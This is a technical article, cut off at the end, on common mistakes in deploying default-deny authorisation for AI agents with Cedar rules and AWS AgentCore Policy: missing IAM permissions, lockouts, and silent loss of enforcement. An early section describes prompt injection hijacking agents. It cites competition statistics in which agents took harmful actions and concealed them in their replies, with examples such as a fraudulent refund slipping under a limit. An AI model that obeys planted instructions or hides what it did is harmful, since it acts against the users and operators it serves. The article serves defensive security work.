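# Common mistakes when first deploying default-deny authorisation for AI agents

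## How default-deny authorisation for agents works

Default-deny authorisation for AI agents is a form of access control that refuses every action an agent attempts unless a written rule permits it. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as functions that look up a record or move money. A component separate from the model checks each action against the rules before it takes effect. Teams new to the method tend to make the same few mistakes. They leave the enforcing component without permissions of its own, write rules that block legitimate work or permit too much, and rely on rules that check one action at a time, which miss risks and needs that arise across a series of actions.

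These products are new, and the best-documented one is Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, part of a set of services for running agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced the preview on 2 December 2025, and its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced general availability in thirteen regions on 3 March 2026.

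### Agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol

A language model on its own produces only text. It can suggest a list of steps, but the user has to carry them out one by one, as Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. In an agent, a program surrounding the model carries out the steps instead. The program gives the model a list of tools, watches its output for a request to use one, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, repeating this cycle until the task is done. A request to run a named function with given arguments is known as a tool call.

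Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. In July 2026 the project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The MCP specification gives each tool a name and a schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts. A `tools/list` request returns the available tools, and a `tools/call` request runs one of them. In the version released in July 2026, each request is self-contained and carries the tool's name in a header, so an intermediary can authorise by tool name without reading the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). To enforce a limit on how much money a call may transfer, the intermediary still needs the arguments, which are normally in the body.

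For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent has three tools: `get_order` looks up an order, `process_refund` pays a customer back, and `send_email` writes to the customer. The shop wants to limit each refund to $500. A staff member tells the agent that order 12345 arrived broken and asks it to refund $450.

In ordinary software, a programmer fixes the sequence of calls in advance. An agent composes the sequence while running, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. It may find out that it needs a tool only after seeing an intermediate result, so whoever writes the rules has to do so before anyone knows exactly which calls the job will take.

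### Why the check sits outside the model

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives two reasons why putting the shop's limit in the model's instructions is not enough. A model can confidently choose a harmful action by mistake. An attacker can also manipulate it through prompt injection, by planting instructions in something the agent reads, such as a customer's message or a tool's output. Models do not reliably distinguish commands from data because both arrive as the same stream of tokens.

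There is good evidence that planted text can hijack agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models this way. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, the judging covered both whether the attack triggered the harmful action and whether the agent's final reply concealed it. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, and every model was hijacked at least once, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could read the agent's conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for, so a real attacker without that information should expect a lower success rate from a single attempt. But a real attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, 200 of them at 0.5% each would have about a 63% chance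 of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

Developers have since replaced those models with stronger ones, but the problem remains. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from the security company PromptArmor, contains successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. More training on known attacks does not necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reported a case in which such training made agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

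An agent can also be controlled in other ways. A developer can hard-code the whole workflow, but this gives up the flexibility that was the reason for using a model. A person can approve each action, and the MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. However, AWS warns of approval fatigue, and Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal published by the network company Cloudflare, expects "reflexive clicking" from anyone who has to approve every step. Silverlock also writes that "the prompt is not a perimeter", and instructions to the model are a weaker control than checks inside each tool's code. AWS considers those checks hard to audit once they are scattered over many services. A single checkpoint between the agent and its tools avoids that scattering, and the model cannot override it.

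The checkpoint cannot detect that someone has misled the model, so its protection depends on how closely the rules fit the task. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the agent's real work. In one scenario, an assistant sorting email marks an urgent message as read. A rule that lets the assistant mark messages as read also allows this. In the shop, a fraudulent refund of $450 passes a $500 limit.

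### One request, step by step

AWS's *Policy Overview* traces a $450 refund through AgentCore, and the shop's request takes the same route.

1. The member of staff logs in. The shop's identity provider issues a token, a signed set of statements ("claims") about the user, such as an identifier, `user-123`, and a role, `support`.
2. The model proposes a call to `process_refund` with order 12345 and amount 450. The agent's program sends it, with the token attached, to the gateway, the service between agents and tools through which tool calls pass.
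3. The gateway translates the call into a request with four parts. The principal is the user, taken from the token. The action is the tool, the resource is the gateway itself, and the context holds the tool's arguments. The remaining claims, including the role, hang on the principal as tags.
4. The policy engine, the component that compares a request with the written rules, returns allow or deny.
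5. On allow, the gateway passes the call to the tool and hands back the result. On deny, the tool never runs, and the agent receives an error message stating that policy enforcement blocked the call.

Login and authorisation are separate steps. AgentCore's rules are written in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS. According to the Cedar documentation, Cedar is used only to determine what an already authenticated user may do, so something else has to establish who the user is. According to AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service validates tokens and rejects anonymous requests before it evaluates the access policies attached to a gateway.

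The four parts of the request also differ in how trustworthy they are. The claims come from the identity provider, and the model cannot alter them. The model supplies the arguments, so a rule has to treat the amount and the order number as values an attacker might have influenced. A rule about particular orders has to read the order number from those arguments, because the resource is the gateway and not the order.

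A denial goes back to the model as text. The MCP specification encourages this so that the model can use the error to correct itself and retry. A denial may therefore lead the model to try again with different arguments.

### The decision rule

Cedar has two kinds of rule, permit and forbid. The shop begins with three rules, shown here with the gateway's long identifier shortened and refunds in whole dollars:

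```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___get_order",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
);

permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 };

forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___process_refund",
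  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "trainee"
};
```

In an example policy, any logged-in user's agent may look up orders and refund up to $500, but trainees may not issue refunds. Nobody has yet written a rule for `send_email`, so it is denied by default. Small mistakes in such rules matter. The refund example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses `<` although the stated requirement is "$500 or less", so it refuses a refund of exactly $500.

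A rule matches a request when the principal, action and resource fit and the conditions hold. The engine then returns allow if and only if at least one permit matches the request and no forbid matches it. Writing P(r) for the set of permits that match a request r, and F(r) for the set of forbids that match it:

allow(r) ⇔ P(r) ≠ ∅ and F(r) = ∅

In every other case the answer is deny. Four requests to `process_refund` cover all the combinations.

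| Request | A permit matches | A forbid matches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support worker, $450 | yes | no | allow |
| Support worker, $650 | no | no | deny |
| Trainee, $450 | yes | yes | deny |
| Trainee, $650 | no | yes | deny |

Under default-deny, the engine denies any request that no permit covers. It denies the support worker's $650 refund because no permit covers that amount, even though no rule forbids it. The trainee's $450 refund does match a permit, but the engine denies it because it also matches a forbid, which overrides any number of permits.

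In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) wrote this logic in a few lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that it behaves as intended. The engine denies a request if any forbid rule matches or if no permit rule matches. Rule order and duplicates don't affect the decision, so an author can add a rule anywhere in the file. The proofs cover how the engine combines rules, but not whether a rule expresses what its author wanted. Cedar also ignores any rule whose evaluation ends in an error. This is harmless for a permit, but ignoring a forbid could allow a request that the rule was meant to block.

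Default deny has two consequences that catch newcomers out. A forbid can never produce an allow. Cedar lets an author attach an `unless` clause to a forbid, as in "forbid refunds unless the user is a manager", but the clause only exempts managers from the prohibition, and they still need a separate permit. An engine with no rules also denies everything, as AWS's *Policy authoring guide* notes, so a team that attaches a new, empty engine to a working gateway and enforces its decisions will block every tool call.

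These rules each apply to one request in isolation. AWS has since added a second language, Dogwood, whose rules can also depend on what the agent did earlier in the session. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reported that AWS released it as open source in August. Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, and the permit and forbid logic stays the same.

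### Tools the agent never sees

The policy engine also affects which tools an agent can see. MCP allows a server to vary its tool list with the caller's authorisation, and AgentCore's gateway leaves out tools that the rules would always refuse. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the gateway lists a tool if there are any circumstances in which the engine would permit the principal to call it. The test is this lenient because there are no arguments to check at the time of listing.

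The support worker's list contains `get_order` and `process_refund`. `process_refund` appears because some refunds are permissible, but a call for $650 still fails when the agent makes it. A trainee's list contains only `get_order`, because the forbid rule covers every refund. No user's list includes `send_email`.

AWS presents the filtering as a safety gain, because a model cannot try to use a tool that is hidden from it. The filtering can also make a forgotten permit harder to notice. If the shop meant to let the agent email customers but forgot the permit, the agent behaves as though the email tool did not exist. Because it never tries to send an email, there may be no denied call in the logs.

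The engine does not check everything an agent does. MCP servers can offer prompts (reusable templates) and resources (documents and data to read) alongside tools, and AgentCore's gateway allows requests for prompts and resources regardless of the rules. The gateway also cannot check traffic that bypasses it. Silverlock points out that carefully controlling tool calls achieves little if the agent can open its own connection to anywhere on the internet, so the network needs matching restrictions.

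### Two permission systems

The Cedar rules govern what the agent may do with its tools. Identity and access management (IAM), AWS's own system of permissions for people and services, governs what the gateway may do inside Amazon's cloud. Whenever a person or service sends a request to an AWS service, AWS establishes who is asking and then decides whether to allow it, in the sequence that AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* sets out. The gateway makes its requests under an execution role, an IAM identity that a service assumes while running and whose permissions limit what the service can do. Among other things, that role needs permission to consult the policy engine.

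A refund goes through only if both systems allow it. A correct Cedar permit for `process_refund` does not authorise the gateway to query the policy engine, and a broad execution role does not let the agent call a tool that no permit covers.

They are easy to confuse, partly because IAM, like Cedar, denies by default and lets a prohibition override a permission, as AWS notes in an account of Cedar's design. IAM identities can also appear in Cedar rules. A gateway accepts either login tokens of the kind described above or IAM credentials, and with IAM credentials the caller's IAM identity becomes the principal. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, such a principal has no tags, so the shop's rule about trainees would have to match text in the caller's identifier instead of a role.

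### Enforce mode and log-only mode

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* defines two modes for attaching a policy engine to a gateway. In enforce mode, the gateway blocks the calls that the engine denies. In log-only mode, the engine records each decision, but the gateway does not act on it. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* reference recommends testing in log-only mode first to avoid unintended denials.

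### The same pattern elsewhere

Silverlock's proposal for Cloudflare has the same default as AWS's design. The program that runs the agent's tool calls allows a call because a policy for the task names it, "not because the agent asked for it". Silverlock explains that this layer is still needed with MCP because the protocol's own authorisation scheme does not supply the rules for each tool or argument that the proposal calls for. The program running the agent or the server behind the tool has to enforce those rules.

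Cerbos, an open-source policy engine, denies any request that no rule explicitly allows. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, evaluates Cedar rules inside the agent's own program rather than at a separate gateway. It denies a call when no permit rule matches, and denies every call when its identity lookup finds no user. With this design, a team doesn't have to run a gateway, but the rules apply only to agents whose developers turned the check on.

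## Documentation and a fault report: permissions missing from the enforcing role

A gateway with correct Cedar rules will still refuse every tool call if its execution role lacks permission to query the policy engine, because it never gets a decision.

### What the gateway's role has to allow

AWS, in *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions*, lists three permissions that the execution role needs before the gateway can enforce rules.

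| Permission | When the gateway uses it | Resources it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| `AuthorizeAction` | An agent calls a tool, and the gateway needs an allow or deny for that call | The policy engine and the gateway |
| `PartiallyAuthorizeActions` | An agent requests the tool list, and the gateway needs to know which tools the caller could ever use | The policy engine and the gateway |
| `GetPolicyEngine` | The gateway reads the engine's configuration | The policy engine |

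In the shop, `AuthorizeAction` checks a $450 refund. `PartiallyAuthorizeActions` handles the listing that hides `process_refund` from trainees. It is "partial" because the engine has the caller and the tool at that point, but not the amount.

An IAM statement pairs permissions with resources, each identified by an Amazon Resource Name (ARN), a string that gives the service, region, account and item. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore* lists both the gateway and the policy engine as required resources for `AuthorizeAction` and `PartiallyAuthorizeActions`, so a statement that limits those permissions to particular resources must include both types. This makes sense because each query involves both the gateway that received the call and the engine that holds the rules. With both ARNs in place, the shop's role can query the shop's engine about the shop's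 gateway but cannot query another team's. If the engine's ARN is missing or mistyped, the gateway reports that it cannot find or access the policy engine, even though the engine exists.

The role also needs a trust policy, which determines who may assume it. AWS's version allows only the AgentCore service to do so, acting for one account in one region. The role also needs permissions for the gateway's other work, such as running the functions behind the tools, writing logs and traces, and reading stored secrets. An older gateway's role may have all the permissions for that work and still lack all three policy permissions.

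### The Classmethod case

*When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine* (Jinno, 2025), published three days after AWS announced the preview, describes a gateway in this state. Jinno, who works at the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, compared two gateways. One came from AWS's tutorial for the new policy feature. Jinno had built the other earlier in the AWS console and then linked a policy engine to it from the console's policy screen. A request for the tool list succeeded on the tutorial gateway and failed on the older one.

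Jinno first suspected the Cedar rules, deleted all of them for both gateways, and requested the tool lists again. An engine with no rules should hide every tool, and the tutorial gateway did return an empty list. The older gateway returned the error "InternalServerException - Policy evaluation failed for list tools". Since neither gateway had any rules left, the rules could not explain the difference.

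The gateway returned the error in a reply with HTTP status 200, which means success. MCP messages travel in the body of HTTP messages, and the gateway reported the failure there by setting a field named `isError` to true. AWS's *Errors* gives 500 as the status code for an InternalServerException, but that list covers the policy service's own operations, and the gateway seems to have wrapped the failure in its own successful reply. A monitor that counts only HTTP error codes would have missed the failure.

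The log entry for the failed request also gave no cause. It had the severity "ERROR" and repeated that policy evaluation had failed. Jinno then turned on tracing, which records each internal step of a request separately. The `PartiallyAuthorizeActions` step had ended with status 403, meaning the service had refused it. This step produces an empty list when a caller merely lacks a permit, so the 403 suggested that the problem was in IAM.

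So Jinno compared the two execution roles. The tutorial's role allowed every action in the AgentCore service (`bedrock-agentcore:*`) on every AgentCore resource. It could also read any stored secret and run any function in AWS Lambda, the service that hosts the code behind many tools. The role the console had generated for the older gateway allowed only `GetGateway`.

Jinno gave the older gateway the same permissions as the tutorial's gateway, and the error disappeared. After restoring the original role, Jinno found a new IAM policy that contained the three missing permissions, limited to the right gateway and engine. With that policy in use, the gateway again returned a normal empty list.

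This is good evidence that the missing permissions caused the error, because the gateway and the engine stayed the same and the error went away under two different sets of permissions that both included the three. Jinno added all three at once, so the test does not show which of them were needed. The trace directly implicated only `PartiallyAuthorizeActions`.

The wildcard had hidden the requirement from anyone who learned on the tutorial gateway. AWS's *QuickStart* for an older toolkit has the same drawback. Its script calls a function named `fix_iam_permissions` after creating the gateway and waits 30 seconds for the change to take effect, but the *QuickStart* doesn't explain which permissions were wrong. A developer who later builds a gateway by hand has no reason to expect the problem.

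The role's name may also mislead people looking for the fix. Jinno and one AWS note both refer to the role that needs editing as the gateway's "Service-Linked Role". In IAM, that term normally means a role that a service defines for itself and whose permissions customers cannot change. AgentCore has such a role, which AWS uses to manage network interfaces, but it is unrelated to this fault. The role that needs the permissions is the ordinary execution role whose ARN appears in the gateway's settings.

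### Which ways of creating a gateway leave the permissions out

Jinno found that the console added the permissions when the user linked an engine while creating the gateway, or changed the role from the gateway screen. It did not add them when the user linked an engine from the policy screen. AWS still warns that linking an engine to an existing gateway in the policy console may leave the role unchanged.

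AWS's instructions lead many teams to attach the policy engine after the gateway is already working. *Create a policy engine* requires a working gateway. AWS's written procedure for creating a gateway in the console has no step for a policy engine, so anyone who follows it has to attach one afterwards. *Update existing gateway with Policy Engine* gives commands that attach the engine directly in enforce mode, with no step for checking the role's permissions. A team that follows these pages in order can take a working gateway out of service with one command.

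When a team creates a gateway with the general AWS command line or the Python software kit, it supplies the role itself, as the examples in AWS's *Create an AgentCore gateway using the API* show. Those commands don't add permissions to the role, so the team has to add them.

The sources disagree about the AgentCore CLI, a separate command-line tool that creates a role when the user does not provide one. According to AWS's permissions guide, that role can run tools but lacks the three policy permissions, which the user must add by hand. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, reported in July that the CLI grants them automatically when it creates the engine from scratch, but that a user who attaches an engine to an existing gateway still has to add them.

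Jinno's account is the better evidence for the version tested, 1.0.0-preview.16. Jinno deployed a gateway and an engine together in enforce mode, and the gateway allowed a harmless request and blocked a violent one, which it could not have done without consulting the engine. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* also uses the CLI in enforce mode with no step for adding permissions, so it would fail if the permissions guide were right in every case. The permissions guide may describe an older version, or a gateway deployed before its engine. Since the next version may behave differently, it is safest to check the role's permissions after deployment and before enforcing anything.

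### Error messages and their causes

Several faults leave an agent without its tools, and they need different repairs. A team that mistakes a missing IAM permission for a missing Cedar permit may keep loosening its rules without fixing the problem. The table lists the messages and symptoms from AWS's documentation and Jinno's two reports.

| Symptom | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| "Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement", followed by a note that no policy applies | A genuine denial: no permit covers the call | Write a permit if the call is legitimate; leave the role alone |
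| The same message, followed by the name of a rule | A genuine denial: a forbid matches the call | Review that rule |
| An empty tool list and no error | The engine works, but the rules could never permit this caller to use any tool | Write the missing permits |
| "InternalServerException - Policy evaluation failed", and the gateway refuses every tool call | The execution role lacks the policy permissions | Add all three to the execution role |
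| The gateway cannot find or access the policy engine | The role's IAM statement has a wrong ARN or omits the engine | List both the engine and the gateway |
| No error in log-only mode, then failure on the switch to enforce mode | The execution role lacks `GetPolicyEngine` | Add it before testing starts |
| A new rule ends in the state `CREATE_FAILED`, with "Insufficient permissions to call gateway" | The administrator's role lacks `InvokeGateway` | Add it to the administrator's role |
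| `AccessDenied` on `GetWorkloadAccessToken` | The execution role lacks a permission that temporal policies need | Add it to the execution role |
| "a guardrail policy could not be evaluated", with a missing attribute | In Jinno's test, one guardrail rule covered two different kinds of target | Write one rule for each target |

The message for a genuine denial starts with "AuthorizeActionException", which distinguishes it from the permissions fault. The end of the message has changed since December 2025, when Jinno saw it refer to "no determining policies". AWS's current example ends with "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)". An alert that searches for the whole old message would miss the new one.

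A missing `GetPolicyEngine` permission is the hardest fault to notice. AWS warns that it fails silently in log-only mode and appears only after the switch to enforce mode. A team could run a two-week trial without seeing an error, conclude that its rules were sound, and then lose access to every tool when it turned on enforcement.

An uneventful log does not rule this out. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* compared gateway log entries from log-only mode and found no visible difference between calls the engine would have allowed and those it would have denied. One entry recorded a $2,000 refund as successfully processed. It is therefore worth finding at least one actual decision in the traces before trusting the trial. AWS also has a debug setting, off by default in the AgentCore CLI, that adds detail to the gateway's error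 replies.

### The administrator's role

People who build gateways and write rules work under a second role, which AWS calls the resource management role. The gateway never uses it at runtime. AWS's sample policy for it contains these permissions, which belong to the AgentCore service unless they start with `iam:`.

| Purpose | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Gateways and the targets behind them | Create, update, get, delete and list for gateways and gateway targets, plus `InvokeGateway` |
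| Policy engines | Create, update, get, delete and list |
| Rules | Create, update, get, delete and list |
| Drafting rules from plain language | `StartPolicyGeneration`, `GetPolicyGeneration`, `ListPolicyGenerations`, `ListPolicyGenerationAssets` |
| How far a rule may reach | `ManageResourceScopedPolicy` for rules about a specific gateway, `ManageAdminPolicy` for rules that cover gateways by wildcard |
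| Finding engines and rules while an encryption key is unusable | `ListPolicyEngineSummaries`, `GetPolicyEngineSummary`, `ListPolicySummaries`, `GetPolicySummary` |
| Assigning and inspecting IAM roles | `iam:PassRole`, `iam:GetRole`, `iam:GetRolePolicy`, `iam:ListAttachedRolePolicies`, `iam:ListRolePolicies` |

`InvokeGateway` is easy to leave out because its name suggests a permission for agents that call tools. Administrators need it because AgentCore checks each new rule against the gateway. If a rule refers to `Shop___process_refund`, AgentCore contacts the gateway to confirm that the tool exists, using the permissions of whoever submitted the rule.

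The request to create the rule succeeds and returns an identifier, but the rule then changes to `CREATE_FAILED`. The error message is misleading because it names the gateway, and adding permissions to the gateway's execution role does not fix the problem. A deployment script that treats the identifier as proof of success will wrongly report that the rule is in force. Under default-deny, a missing permit rule blocks work, and a missing forbid rule may allow a dangerous call.

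AWS's sample administrator policy also lacks permissions that its own guide requires. The policy allows `iam:PassRole`, the permission to assign a role to a service, only for roles whose names contain "BedrockAgentCore". Later in the guide, AWS's example commands create an execution role called `MyGatewayExecutionRole`, which an administrator with only the sample permissions could not assign to a gateway. AWS also lists tagging among the administrator's tasks, but the policy does not allow it. These gaps are small, but a team that copies the examples will run into them on its first day.

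Anyone who deploys through the AgentCore CLI needs further permissions, such as permission to read the deployment records that the tool keeps in the account. AWS gives no single minimal policy because the required permissions depend on what each project contains.

### Extra permissions for temporal and guardrail rules

A role with the three policy permissions can still fail later, when the team starts to use a newer kind of rule that depends on earlier events in a session. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the execution role also needs `GetWorkloadAccessToken` for these rules. The gateway uses this permission to obtain a workload access token, a credential that carries the caller's session identity, so that it can connect one request with the next.

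AWS limits that permission to the account's default directory of workload identities and the gateway's entries in it. The gateway uses the permission only when it has an engine attached and the caller sends a session identifier. A role without the permission can therefore work normally for months, then fail when the team turns on temporal policies. A request that omits the session identifier also fails, with a validation error, but in that case the calling program needs fixing.

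Guardrail rules make a decision depend on a classifier's score, for example for violent language or signs of prompt injection. Jinno explains that the policy service obtains the score using the credentials of the gateway's execution role, so that role needs `bedrock:InvokeGuardrailChecks`. According to AWS's *Set up permissions*, this permission can't be restricted to a particular guardrail resource because none exists, so the statement has to apply to `*`, even where reviewers normally reject wildcards.

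Jinno's working policy includes one more permission, `CheckAuthorizePermissions`, which is missing from both the three in AWS's permissions guide and AWS's reference list of AgentCore actions. AWS advises readers of the guide to verify "all four permissions" but names only three. Jinno did not test whether the gateway works without the extra permission. If a team's gateway still fails with the three documented permissions, adding this one is reasonable to try.

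### The wildcard role and a scoped alternative

Jinno first fixed the InternalServerException by giving the execution role `bedrock-agentcore:*`. In its tutorials, AWS tells readers who get an `AccessDeniedException` to "Check IAM permissions for bedrock-agentcore:*". That may only mean checking the permissions whose names begin with `bedrock-agentcore:`, but a hurried developer could easily read it as an instruction to grant them all.

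The wildcard covers well over a hundred actions in AWS's reference list. They let the gateway's role rewrite or delete the rules the gateway is supposed to enforce, and delete the policy engine itself. The role can also retrieve the API keys and login tokens that AgentCore stores for outside services, run commands on agents' runtime environments and process payments. It can call `GetWorkloadAccessTokenForUserId`, which issues a token on behalf of a user given only a user identifier. AWS advises production teams to deny that action explicitly if their systems always have a signed login token to check.

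The wildcard gives the agent itself no new tools, but it is dangerous if anything lets a request act with the role's own authority, such as a badly configured tool that uses the gateway's role to call AWS services. That mistake exposes little if the role is narrow, but with the wildcard it could expose the rules themselves. A separate enforcement point is of little use if the requests it screens can lead to changes in its rules.

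One practical advantage of the wildcard `bedrock-agentcore:*` is that it already includes `GetWorkloadAccessToken`, so a later move to temporal policies would not break the gateway. It would not prevent a failure caused by a missing guardrail permission, because that permission belongs to a different service, with the prefix `bedrock:`.

For the shop, a scoped policy would look like this, with invented identifiers:

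```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "QueryShopRules",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "bedrock-agentcore:PartiallyAuthorizeActions",
        "bedrock-agentcore:AuthorizeAction"
      ],
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:gateway/shop-gateway-k3m9x2p7qa",
        "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:policy-engine/shop_rules-t6w1z8r4cd"
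      ]
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ReadShopEngine",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "bedrock-agentcore:GetPolicyEngine",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:policy-engine/shop_rules-t6w1z8r4cd"
    }
  ]
}
```

The permissions for running the tools go in separate statements. If the shop deletes its gateway and builds a new one, the new gateway gets a different identifier, so a policy that lists exact identifiers no longer matches it and the original fault returns. Jinno's final policy used a pattern of the form `gateway/my-gateway-*`, which still matches after a rebuild under the same name. It would also match a gateway called `my-gateway-test`.

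As a middle course, a team in a hurry can start by allowing only the three permissions, but on all gateways and engines in the account, as AWS does in its troubleshooting example. It can then narrow the resources before production. Most of the safety comes from restricting the actions, because these three only read settings and evaluate rules. The wildcard role is still useful as a brief diagnostic on a test gateway. Jinno used it that way to confirm that IAM was the cause, then removed it.

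### Similar dependencies on other platforms

Other gateways also need their own credentials for the services they consult. The documentation for agentgateway, an open-source gateway for agent traffic that can run on Kubernetes, describes how to connect it to Amazon's guardrail service. The administrator stores AWS credentials for the gateway and must make sure they allow it to call the service. AgentCore has the same dependency, but the requirement is harder to overlook in agentgateway because the administrator has to supply the credentials explicitly.

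Agentgateway and AgentCore report such faults differently. When agentgateway lacks a credential for a service behind it, the client receives status 500 and the message "backend authentication failed", and the access log records the full cause. The documented example involves a missing token for Copilot rather than a policy check, so the comparison is loose. But in Jinno's case, AgentCore returned a success code and a log entry that gave no cause. An operator would probably have found the fault sooner with a plain error and an informative log.

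A team can also replace AWS's policy engine with its own, which swaps one dependency for several. Kotamraju's *Policy-Driven Authorization for AI Agents with Kyverno and AWS AgentCore* describes such a design for the software company Nirmata. AgentCore's gateway passes each call to an interceptor, a small Lambda function, which forwards the details to Kyverno, a Kubernetes policy engine. According to AWS, the gateway's execution role then needs the `lambda:InvokeFunction` permission for the interceptor.

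The gateway must also be able to reach the interceptor. Kotamraju found that the gateway could not call a function inside a private network and failed with an `InterceptorException`. Nirmata's solution keeps the function outside the private network and makes Kyverno reachable from there through a load balancer or an API gateway. This opens a new network path to the policy engine, and that path needs its own protection.

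When the interceptor denies a call, its reply must contain only a response for the agent. If the reply also contains a request for the tool, the gateway may ignore the denial and run the tool anyway. This is more dangerous than a missing IAM permission, which in enforce mode stops every call. Nirmata's sample rule is also not default-deny, because it allows everything except deletions in production.

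### How often the fault occurs

AWS's guide and Jinno's first report describe the same fault in nearly the same words, including the unusual use of "Service-Linked Role", so one may have drawn on the other. Together they establish that a role without the policy permissions disables the gateway, and that attaching an engine late reliably leaves the role without them. Neither source gives the number of gateways affected. The entry in a troubleshooting guide suggests that AWS expects customers to meet the problem, but AWS could have added it after a handful of support requests or after thousands. Jinno published because finding the cause had taken a long time, and a team that spots the 403 within minutes has little reason to write about it.

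## Fault reports: agents locked out, and enforcement lost without notice

A mistake in the rules or the encryption settings can lock an agent out of all its tools, even when the gateway's execution role has every permission it needs. Other mistakes remove the authorisation checks, and the agent keeps working.

*Everything is Under Control*, by mgbec, a member of AWS's Community Builders programme, is the fullest first-hand account of both problems. It describes a test gateway controlled by user login through Amazon Cognito (an AWS identity provider), Cedar rules, and two interceptors. One interceptor limited each user's calls per hour, and the other removed personal data from replies.

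This was one person's test project, and mgbec acknowledges that some of the trouble may have been user error. Most published fault reports on AgentCore come from similar test systems, and people whose deployments go smoothly seldom write about them. These reports are good evidence that a fault can happen and that a particular fix works, but they are not good evidence of how common the fault is in production.

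### An engine with no permit rules

The order in which teams set up AgentCore makes it easy to enforce an engine that has no rules yet. A rule about a specific tool must contain the gateway's ARN, which AWS assigns only when it creates the gateway. Teams following the AWS tutorial therefore deploy twice, first to create the gateway and then to add the rule with the ARN filled in. The first deployment attaches the engine in enforce mode, so the gateway refuses every call until the second deployment finishes. Jinno used the same order in the guardrail test. The gap between deployments does no harm on a new gateway, but it causes an outage on one that agents already use. Teams can avoid this by attaching the engine in log-only mode until the rules are in place.

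An engine that contains only forbid rules also refuses every request. AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* lists this as a common pitfall and gives the example of someone who forbids amounts over $1,000 and expects smaller ones to go through.

A third way to leave an engine with no active rules is to confuse its two log-only settings. An administrator can set either the whole engine or a single rule to log-only. If a single rule is log-only, AWS leaves it out of the decision and enforces the rest. This loosens enforcement if the rule is a forbid, but tightens it if the rule is a permit, because the calls it used to allow no longer have a matching permit. Someone who reacted to a lockout by setting every rule to log-only, instead of the engine, would block every call.

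The default mode depends on the tool. AWS's guide to log-only testing lists enforce as the engine's default, but its API reference makes the mode a required field, so there is no default there. AWS says the Cloud Development Kit (CDK), a library for defining AWS resources in program code, defaults to log-only. A developer who omits the mode in the CDK and expects enforcement gets a gateway that blocks nothing, so it is safest to set the mode explicitly every time.

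The first sign of an engine without permits is usually an empty tool list, and the trace can confirm the cause. In a denial Classmethod recorded, the `AuthorizeAction` step completed with status 200, its decision was `DENY`, and its list of determining policies was empty. If the role lacked permissions, the policy step in the trace would fail instead.

Adding permits for the tools the agent needs fixes the lockout, and AWS applies them within a few seconds. Switching the engine to log-only also ends the lockout, but it suspends every forbid. The switch also requires updating the gateway, which can delete other settings if done carelessly.

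A team that adds permits one by one can miss something that a permitted action depends on. A well-known example comes from Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs in containers. The *Network Policies* page of its documentation gives a default-deny rule that blocks all outgoing traffic from every pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers. If a team then allows its program to reach a payment service, the program still cannot connect by name, because it first has to look up the service's address, and the lookup is outgoing traffic too. The first sign is a name-lookup error or timeout, which looks like a fault in the name server. The fix is another rule that allows traffic to the cluster's name servers on port 53 over UDP and TCP. The shop would make the same kind of mistake if it permitted `process_refund` but not `get_order`, since the agent could then pay refunds but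 not look up the orders.

Some refusals come from rate limits rather than the authorisation rules. mgbec allowed 20 calls an hour for marketing staff, 50 for engineers and 100 for administrators, and the counters carried over from one test to the next. After one test used up marketing's allowance, a second test within the hour failed immediately. The limiter returned status 429 (too many requests), which distinguishes this case from a policy denial. Clearing the counters or waiting for the next hour restores access.

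### Names that stop matching

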